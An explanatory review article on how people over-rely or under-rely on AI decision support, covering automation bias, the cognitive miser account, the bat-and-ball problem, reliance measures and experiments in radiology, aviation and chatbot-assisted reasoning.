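# Cognitive miser and cognitive forcing accounts of reliance on AI decision support

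## AI advice and the two ways of relying on it wrongly

In AI decision support, a machine gives a person an answer or a recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans and some recruiters rank job applicants this way. People often accept the advice when it is wrong and sometimes reject it when it is right. One explanation treats people as cognitive misers, who spend as little mental effort as a situation allows and so don't check the advice. The corresponding remedy is the cognitive forcing function, a step that designers add at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgment and make the person think. Psychologists dispute the explanation, and trials of the remedy have had mixed results. Judging either requires a clear definition of wrong reliance and an understanding of how experimenters measure it.

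### Four outcomes

A radiologist grades a mammogram on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI displays its own category next to the image. That category is either right or wrong, and the radiologist either adopts it or overrules it, so the case can end in four ways.

| | Radiologist accepts | Radiologist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
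| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means judging case by case, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything from an excellent AI will seldom go wrong, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes such a person as merely complying with the system. All three terms refer to behavior, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is not a feeling or an attitude. A doctor who distrusts a system may, for example, follow it anyway because the waiting room is full.

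Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists in this situation. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. According to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison doesn't include readings done without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made on their own.

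Doctors also err by rejecting correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners looked for signs of disease in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis.

### Automation bias

Research on this problem began in aviation, before today's AI. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase "automation bias" to Mosier and colleagues, who had studied pilots in a simulated flight. They defined it as treating a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024). That is, the person relies on the machine's output instead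 of looking and checking. This leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction or announcement from the machine.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of wrong reliance. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks in which they kept a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate, so the correct policy was to rely on the gauges.

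The aid led students to make errors that those working alone rarely made. On the six events that the aid missed, students with the aid responded correctly 65% of the time, against 97% for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. But because the aid was right most of the time, students who had it did better over all 100 events, with 88.67% correct against 83.68%.

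Both kinds of error occur in radiology. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the trade site AuntMinnie, describes omission errors in an experiment where readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes commission errors in a study where some brain scans carried a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

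Automation bias and over-reliance are related, but the older term, automation bias, refers to a process (the person did not look), while over-reliance refers only to the result. Alberdi and colleagues worry that even "over-reliance" implies a cause. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If it marks many harmless spots, readers spend time and attention explaining them away, may not finish searching the image, and so miss a cancer. Those readers make more errors with the software than without it, even though they have not become complacent or deferred to it. A count of errors after wrong advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people were saving effort.

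### How experimenters measure reliance

In most laboratory studies, experimenters choose a task with known answers and fix the share of wrong advice in advance, because a very accurate AI might not make a single error in the few dozen cases that a participant has time for. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays, 12 of them wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. They picked three listings that their AI had classified correctly for every one it had got wrong, so its accuracy among the listings shown was 75%.

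The experimenters then compute an over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and an under-reliance rate, the share of correct recommendations that they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why a single rate of following advice is not enough. Suppose an AI is right in two thirds of a set of yes-or-no cases and people follow it two thirds of the time. At that same rate of following, they could get every case right by overruling the AI only where it is wrong, or just one third right by overruling it only where it is correct.

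Measured reliance also depends on which decision the experimenter scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists graded breast scans and chose what to do next for each patient. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the scan correctly, they still changed the plan to suit the AI. An experimenter who scored only the grades would have counted the trainees as independent in those cases.

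Agreement with wrong advice is not yet reliance on it, since the person may have reached the same answer alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, were able to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI worked out a diagnosis every time, but the doctors saw it in only about half of the consultations. When the AI was wrong and visible, doctors gave its wrong diagnosis as their own first choice in 29 of 51 cases. When it was wrong and hidden, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47. Hard cases mislead people and machines alike. A naive count would put over-reliance at 57%, when doctors with no advice to rely on made the identical mistake in 40% of the consultations where the hidden AI was wrong.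 The remaining difference was not statistically significant. (One of the authors works for the company that makes the tool.)

The usual way round this is to have people answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so. Schemmer and colleagues built a pair of measures on such first answers, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out as follows:

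- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person keeps the first answer.

Both measures equal 1 for a person who relies perfectly. They exclude cases in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. These cases can make up most of the data. In the endoscopy experiment, the examiner was already right, the AI agreed and the examiner stayed right in 60.8% of all decisions. About half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis still use a simpler count that includes such cases, so a person who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it when the AI agrees is counted as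 over-relying. Two published over-reliance rates may therefore measure different things.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI that was right on 95% of them. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104 and were usually wrong, with only 33 correct final diagnoses.

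However, recording a first answer does not remove all doubt about what caused a later change. In the same data, 46 correct first diagnoses became wrong on the second reading, and in 33 of these the doctor had originally agreed with the AI, so its advice is very unlikely to have caused the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the ordinary inconsistency of reading the same picture twice, months apart. Some changes toward the AI's answer presumably have the same cause. Asking for a first answer also alters the decision itself, enough that some designers use it as a forcing function.

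### Combined accuracy

For a patient, what counts in the end is how often the final decision is right. Two baselines help here: unaided accuracy, the share of cases a person gets right without AI advice, and the accuracy of the AI alone. Combined accuracy is the share that the person gets right with the advice, over all cases. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then

combined accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

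In a yes-or-no task, accuracy is 1 minus the under-reliance rate when the AI is right and 1 minus the over-reliance rate when the AI is wrong, because a person who rejects wrong advice must be right. With more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer.

In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. At first, people accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. A warning added to the screen then makes them more suspicious of all the AI's recommendations.

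| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Combined accuracy | 82% | 78% |

The formula gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82 for the first column and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78 for the second. People make more mistakes after the warning, even though over-reliance has dropped by 20 percentage points. Per 100 cases, they caught four more of the AI's errors but rejected eight more of its correct answers. Their accuracy fell from slightly above the AI's own to slightly below it, so an experimenter who reported only the over-reliance rate would wrongly call the warning a success.

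The used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues is a real example of the same arithmetic in reverse. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with explanations. The second group rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% of the time against 43.8%), although that difference could be chance, and accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%). Because the AI was right three times out of four, the gain from accepting more right advice outweighed the loss from rejecting less wrong advice, and combined accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%. The second group agreed with the AI more often but was no better at telling good advice from bad, and participants would have scored 75% by always agreeing.

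Because experimenters choose *a*, the overall accuracy they report does not apply to an AI with a different error rate. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, so their overall accuracy was 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62%. With an AI that was right in 95% of cases, the same behavior would give about 77%. This assumes that radiologists treat advice the same way however often it is wrong, which may well be false.

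### System 1 and System 2

None of these measures records how the person was thinking. To describe that, researchers on AI advice usually borrow psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast, intuitive judgment, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful reasoning, also called analytic thinking. A radiologist who glances at the AI's category, thinks it looks about right and moves on is using System 1, while one who rechecks the image for evidence against it is using System 2. Neither label implies that the answer is right. It is disputed whether people stay with System 1 to save effort.

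## What it means to call people cognitive misers

Psychologists suspected that people avoid mental effort long before the term "cognitive miser" appeared. Gordon Allport, writing about prejudice in 1954, argued that people like ready-made categories because these save work and because "effort, except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable". According to Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Shelley Taylor called people "cognitive misers" in 1981. She and Susan Fiske popularized the phrase with their 1984 textbook, *Social Cognition*.

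Fiske and Taylor argued that people take shortcuts because they can process only a small part of the information they meet. They were disputing Fritz Heider's picture of ordinary people as naive scientists, who gather evidence about one another and weigh it dispassionately. Their point was mostly about limited capacity and had little to do with motivation.

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, moved the emphasis from what people can do to what they do by default, so on his account someone with ample capacity can still be a miser. In *Why Do People Favor Opinion Over Scientific Evidence?*, he writes that people approach a problem with the least tiring mental process available. That is usually System 1, and according to Evans and Stanovich (2013), people keep its answer unless deliberate reasoning intervenes. Stanovich sees an evolutionary reason for the default, since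 solving one problem with little effort leaves capacity for others. The default becomes a problem when the easy cues are misleading or much less informative than cues that take more effort to use.

### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

1. The total splits easily into $1.00 and 10 cents, and "10 cents" comes to mind almost at once.
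2. Anyone who checks that answer finds that it fails. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20.
3. The right answer takes a little algebra. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

A cognitive miser stops after the first step. Wim De Neys and colleagues suggest that people who stop there have swapped the problem for an easier one, in which the bat costs $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball, and 10 cents would be the right answer.

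The bat-and-ball problem is one of three short puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues gave the test to 391 students at two British universities. On this problem, 259 students answered 10 cents, 117 answered correctly and 15 gave another wrong answer. Stanovich and his coauthors have treated low scores on the test as a measure of miserliness.

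### Three claims under one name

People who use the phrase may mean any of the following:

- Mental effort feels unpleasant, and people count it as a cost.
- Between two tasks with the same reward, people tend to choose the less demanding one.
- People stop thinking too early by the standard of their own goals.

Only the last of these is a criticism, because a person can dislike effort and choose the easier task when the choice doesn't matter, yet still think for as long as a decision warrants.

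The most direct evidence comes from putting a monetary value on effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used the N-back task. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy, but the 4-back requires constantly updating a list in memory. Young adults rated the effort of the 4-back at 15.5 on a scale that runs to 21, compared with 6.7 for the 1-back.

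After practicing every level, 25 young and 25 older adults chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The experimenters raised or lowered the smaller offer after each choice until the two options were about equally attractive. Young adults found 98 cents for the 1-back about as attractive as $2 for the 4-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Older adults would give up $1.60. Fear of failing does not fully explain these choices, because pay depended on keeping up effort rather than on accuracy, and the amount people would give up still rose with difficulty after Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and speed.

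Kool and colleagues wrote in 2010 that psychologists had assumed for decades that people choose the less mentally demanding task, but hadn't tested this directly. In their first experiment, 43 people drew 500 cards from two decks, choosing freely between the decks each time. Each card showed a number. If it was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The color, and so the task, changed on 90% of draws in one deck and 10% in the other. The researchers didn't tell participants about this difference. Participants drew from the easier deck, where the task changed less often, 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 preferred it.

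Participants probably didn't choose the easier deck to leave early, since they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. Wanting to avoid mistakes doesn't seem to explain the preference either, because the 14 people who made more mistakes on the easier deck still drew from it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had never noticed any difference between the decks drew from the easier one 71% of the time, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters. Kool and colleagues also found that people avoided subtraction problems that required carrying a digit.

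The preference for less effort is reliable but moderate. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a version of the task and chose the easier option 65% of the time, even though they had nothing to gain from choosing the harder one. People with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), which doesn't fit well with the view that effort avoidance is a sign of poor reasoning.

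**Stopping too early.** Evidence of this is harder to get because the experimenter has to know what people's goals are. One approach is to look for choices that no consistent goal could justify. Stanovich gives a famous example in an essay for Big Questions Online, *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* A disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a program that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when a second group reads about the same programs in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), most prefer the gamble. Stanovich argues that people accept the problem as worded and don't reword it for themselves. That is plausible, but the choices alone don't show whether people were saving effort.

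The Cognitive Reflection Test looks more promising, since people who take a test presumably want to get it right. If wrong answers come from saving effort, they should also come quickly. Stupple and colleagues timed their 391 students and found that those who took longer tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. Of the three puzzles, only the bat-and-ball problem fits the miser account well, because correct answers took longer than the tempting wrong answer, "10 cents". On the other two, correct answers took no reliably longer than the tempting wrong ones. In one of these, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48. They cover half of it on day 47, but many people say 24. The slowest answers came from people who gave neither number. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels" because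 they spend a good deal of effort on a method that doesn't work.

### Other reasons for the same answer

Several quite different people could write down "10 cents", and different things would change their minds.

| | Why this person answers 10 cents | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miser | Could check, and wants to be right, but stops at the first answer | A prompt to check |
| Person without the knowledge | Doesn't know how to set up the sum | Teaching |
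| Satisficer | Finds the answer good enough for the purpose | A stricter standard |
| Motivated tactician | Sees nothing at stake | Higher stakes |
| Resource-rational thinker | Expects checking to cost more than it is worth | Easier checking, or a larger gain from it |

Stanovich distinguishes cognitive misers from people who lack the necessary knowledge, which he calls "mindware". He describes a virus that infects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every infection but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, there will be one true positive and about 50 false alarms, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of having the virus. Most people asked for this chance say 95%, and medical staff make the same mistake. Someone who doesn't know to count the false alarms may think hard for a long time and still say 95%.

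This matters for any remedy that works by making people think. Stupple and colleagues describe experiments in which Valerie Thompson and coworkers printed the test's puzzles in a form that was hard to read. People slowed down, but in two of the experiments only the more able participants gave more correct answers. *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022) cites another experiment, in which people saw four possible answers that didn't include the tempting one, and knew that one of the four was correct. They still failed on 27% of trials, even though some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A fair number of people apparently can't solve these puzzles even without the tempting answer. But success on the other 73% suggests that many who would have given the tempting answer were able to do better, as the miser account requires.

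The economist Herbert Simon described the satisficer, who takes the first option that meets a set standard. Someone who wants only a rough idea of what a ball costs may be content with an answer of 10 cents. Like the cognitive miser, this person saves effort, but they still meet their own goal.

The motivated tactician makes a mental effort only when it matters. Fiske and Taylor later adopted this view, in part because their original account of the miser largely left out motives. One of Kool and colleagues' experiments supports it. Players won a game by either filling or clearing a board of 88 cells, a few pieces at a time. Sometimes the board suddenly changed, so that a player who had been filling it now faced a nearly empty one and would finish sooner by clearing it. Changing plans was mentally demanding because it reversed which key to press for each color. Unpaid players took the slower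 route in 43% of such cases, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no plan to abandon. Among players paid for each finished game, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some players earned 1 cent a game and others 10 cents, but the larger sum made no detectable difference.

For the resource-rational thinker, saving effort is the best choice once effort counts as a cost. The rule is to check an answer only if

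(increase in the chance of being right) × (value of being right) > cost of the effort.

Suppose being right is worth $1 to someone who is 90% sure of their first answer, and checking would reveal the right answer. Checking is then worth 10 cents. If the effort is as unpleasant as losing 15 cents, this person does better to skip it, and will be wrong one time in ten as a result. Kool and colleagues make the same point, saying that a simpler, less accurate strategy can be "subjectively optimal".

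The miser and the resource-rational thinker may behave identically. They differ in whether saving effort was worth it to the person, which nobody can judge from an error alone. The answer also depends on what people give up when they make a mental effort, which researchers haven't settled. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* lists several proposals, including that thinking uses up leisure, or that it occupies capacity that could be doing something else. If the second proposal is right, reluctance to think will often be a sensible response to having other things to think about.

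Levy, a philosopher, explains wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem without appealing to effort. The problem's wording hints at 10 cents, and people learn most of what they know by believing what others tell them, so someone who takes the hint may be reasoning properly from misleading evidence. In support, he notes that people who give the tempting answers don't score much higher than others on a questionnaire about trusting their intuitions. His explanation is speculative for arithmetic puzzles, where the hint is faint. It would apply more naturally to AI advice, which is an explicit recommendation.

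### Doubts about the quick answer

De Neys and colleagues found that people who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than they would have been if the answer had seemed obviously right. They had apparently sensed that something was off. This conflicts with the simplest miser account, in which people give the quick answer because they never notice anything wrong with it.

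Stupple and colleagues take this as evidence for miserliness, since a person who has doubts and still doesn't check looks more like a miser than one who has no doubts. But doubt doesn't tell a person how to find the right answer. Some may look for it, fail, and settle for 10 cents. The response times are consistent with this, since students who gave the tempting answers to the three puzzles typically took about 19 to 25 seconds over them, a long time for a snap judgment. Others may have spent that time talking themselves into the answer they already had. In both cases they were making an effort, and a prompt to think harder might only have prolonged it.

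### People who seek effort

Kool and colleagues argue that for people who do crosswords for fun, as for weight lifters, effort is still a drawback, but other rewards outweigh it. They had some evidence for this. In their first two experiments, a few people seemed to prefer the harder task. No strong preference for it remained when the experimenters changed the position and appearance of the options from one round to the next, which suggests that those few had liked one side of the screen or one color.

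Later experiments suggest that reply is too sweeping. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, researchers adjusted two tasks to each person's skill and made one only slightly harder than the other. As a group, participants were roughly indifferent between the two tasks, and some preferred the harder one.

Psychologists describe such differences with a personality trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a 34-item questionnaire to measure it in 1982, and most researchers now use an 18-item version from 1984. People rate how well each statement describes them, such as a statement that they would like a life full of puzzles to solve. The score measures inclination rather than ability, although people with higher scores tend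 to have slightly higher verbal intelligence. A high score does not guarantee good judgment, since people who enjoy thinking can also elaborate a mistaken hunch at length.

Scores on the questionnaire are somewhat related to what people choose. Westbrook and colleagues' participants ranged from those who always took the easy task to those who always took the hard one, and those who gave up more money to avoid effort had lower need for cognition. But among the 50 participants, willingness to pay explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* also reports that people with high scores tend to prefer more demanding versions of a task. The questionnaire is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a given person will think about a given case.

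### Measuring effort without counting errors

The miser account can easily become circular. If the only evidence that people are misers is that they make errors, then calling them misers does not explain the errors. Appealing to hidden rewards whenever someone works hard makes the problem worse, because then no behavior could count against the account.

Kool and colleagues answer that their hypothesis makes a prediction that could have failed: when the other rewards are equal, people will choose the easier task. That is a good defense of the claim that effort is a cost. It doesn't establish that effort explains any particular mistake, such as the answer "10 cents". For that, researchers need a measure of effort that doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, and they have several:

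- **Choices and prices**, as in the experiments with decks of cards and with the N-back. These measure how much someone dislikes effort in general, but not how much effort went into one answer.
- **Response time**, which is easy to record but ambiguous. A numerate person can be quick and right, and a confused one slow and wrong.
- **Self-report**, which is cheap but imprecise. In Westbrook and colleagues' data, people's ratings of how demanding the N-back felt did not reliably predict their need for cognition, whereas their choices about money did.
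- **Bodily signs.** Pupils widen during mental effort, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) combine pupil size with ratings and choices to study whether people avoid risky decisions that feel effortful. McGuire and Botvinick (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs*, used brain scans and linked the cost of demanding decisions to activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

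A convincing test would combine these measures with a check on knowledge. Researchers would first establish that people can solve a kind of problem and want to get it right. They would then measure those people's aversion to effort on an unrelated task, and see whether the most averse put the least effort into the original problems and make the most mistakes. Without the check on knowledge, researchers couldn't tell whether someone got an algebra problem wrong because they avoided the effort or because they didn't know how to solve it.

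## How saving effort could lead people to accept wrong AI advice

For a cognitive miser, AI advice offers a way to finish a task without thinking it through. The usual argument that this produces over-reliance runs as follows:

1. Checking a piece of AI advice takes effort.
2. People avoid that effort when they can.
3. They form a general rule about how good the AI is, such as "it's usually right".
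4. They apply the rule to each new piece of advice without examining the case.
5. If the AI offers an explanation, they take it as a sign of competence and don't read it for content.
6. So when the advice is wrong, they accept it.

The 2021 nutrition experiment that brought cognitive forcing to AI advice was based on similar reasoning. This reasoning assumes that people who checked the advice would have caught the error, but some might not have. Someone who would have accepted the wrong advice even after careful checking loses no accuracy by skipping the check, and making that person think harder won't help.

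### What checking costs

The effort of checking (premise 1) varies widely. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a tool that shows the claims in an AI's answer about research papers beside the evidence for them, so readers can judge whether the sources support the answer. Checking still took more effort than users thought it was worth. According to *PaperTrail*, people seldom find out whether they were right to doubt an AI, which gives them little reason to try. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that users defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. That fits the miser account, but fewer people are often able to verify advice that takes more effort to check, so inability could also explain the deference.

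Some tasks are short, and checking the advice means doing the whole task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They took about seven seconds per item when working alone, and seeing the AI's verdict saved them less than a second on average. Yet on the items that the AI got wrong, seeing its verdict raised the tutors' error rate from 52% to 66% and the other participants' from 54% to 76%. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, but accepting the advice doesn't seem to have saved them much work. They may have judged each item themselves and followed the AI's verdict when they were unsure.

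The card-deck experiments showed that people tend to avoid effort (premise 2), but only moderately. To test whether that tendency leads people to accept an AI's errors, experimenters need to control those errors and use a task that people can do without the AI.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and ran three such experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. Participants tried seven reworded puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Participants were free to ignore it.

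In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 25 points better and 14 points worse than working alone (the abstract gives 15 for the loss). These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

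The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the wrong advice was the answer that many people give unaided. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, the 14-point loss came entirely from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it, or about 27 correct answers lost per 100 consultations that produced wrong advice. People accepted the wrong advice in about 80 of those 100 consultations, so in roughly two thirds of those 80 they would have been wrong anyway.

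The gap between 92.7% and 79.8% is also relevant to premise 4. People who applied a fixed rule without looking at the case would have accepted right and wrong advice equally often. These participants examined at least some of the advice, though they rarely caught the errors.

People who had the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Receiving more wrong advice did not reliably lower their confidence. The cognitive miser account alone doesn't predict this, because someone who knowingly skips a check has no new reason to feel sure unless they also trust the AI.

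In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they were right 32.6% of the time, against 46.9% for people with no limit. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than people with no limit (on 49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%) and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). If thinking takes more effort in a hurry, cognitive misers should have relied on the AI more. Asking a chatbot also takes time, which may be why they didn't. The hurried participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

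In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0% without them. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The combination did not specifically protect people from bad advice. The accuracy gap between people working alone and people given wrong chatbot answers was 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. People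 apparently thought harder about every puzzle, whether or not they had help.

Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave compared people who accepted wrong advice with people who rejected it and answered correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI multiplied the odds of accepting by 4.36. The same increase in need for cognition multiplied them by 0.46, and in fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, by 0.37. Need for cognition made the least difference of the three, although it is the trait most directly related to the miser account. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice. The figure for trust needs some caution because participants rated their trust after the puzzles, when they had just relied on the chatbot or declined to.

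### Cognitive surrender and System 3

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny and treating them as their own judgment, which they call "cognitive surrender." They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as people do with a calculator. To describe both, they add to System 1 and System 2 a "System 3," which is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in software. In offloading, a person uses System 2 to direct System 3 and check its output, while in surrender they hardly use System 2 at all.

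Surrender overlaps heavily with automation bias, which also means relying on a machine instead of checking. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns particular errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. Yet they measure surrender by counting commission errors. When participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Of these consultations, 73.2% ended in surrender, 19.7% in offloading and 7.1% in a different wrong answer. Even a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation line by line and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

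System 3 also doesn't fit well with the other two. Systems 1 and 2 are ways a person thinks, while a chatbot is something a person can consult, like a colleague or a textbook. To show that AI has a special role in reasoning, experimenters would have to give other participants the same answers from a human adviser, but Shaw and Nave compared the chatbot only with no help. Their results on confidence and voluntary consultation are useful, but "automation bias" describes them about as well as "cognitive surrender" does. The newer term has caught on anyway. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to discuss chatbots that sound human, but notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender.

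### Are explanations read?

Many designers hoped that explanations would help people spot bad advice, but earlier experiments gave only weak evidence that they do. People with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. However, the AIs were so much more accurate than people that almost anything that increased agreement would have helped. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and people with the AI 74.6%.

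In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which their AI was about as accurate as people were. In experiments that predate today's chatbots, 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not reliably improve their results further. Explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

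Premise 5 predicts this result, but it could also occur if people read the explanations and found them persuasive, since even a wrong verdict can have some real evidence in its favor. A pilot by Bansal and colleagues supports this second possibility. Highlighting the words that favored each of the two possible verdicts raised acceptance of wrong advice less than highlighting only the words that favored the AI's verdict. Participants were also confused by explanations that didn't seem to match what the AI did. Neither would have happened if participants had ignored the content of the explanations.

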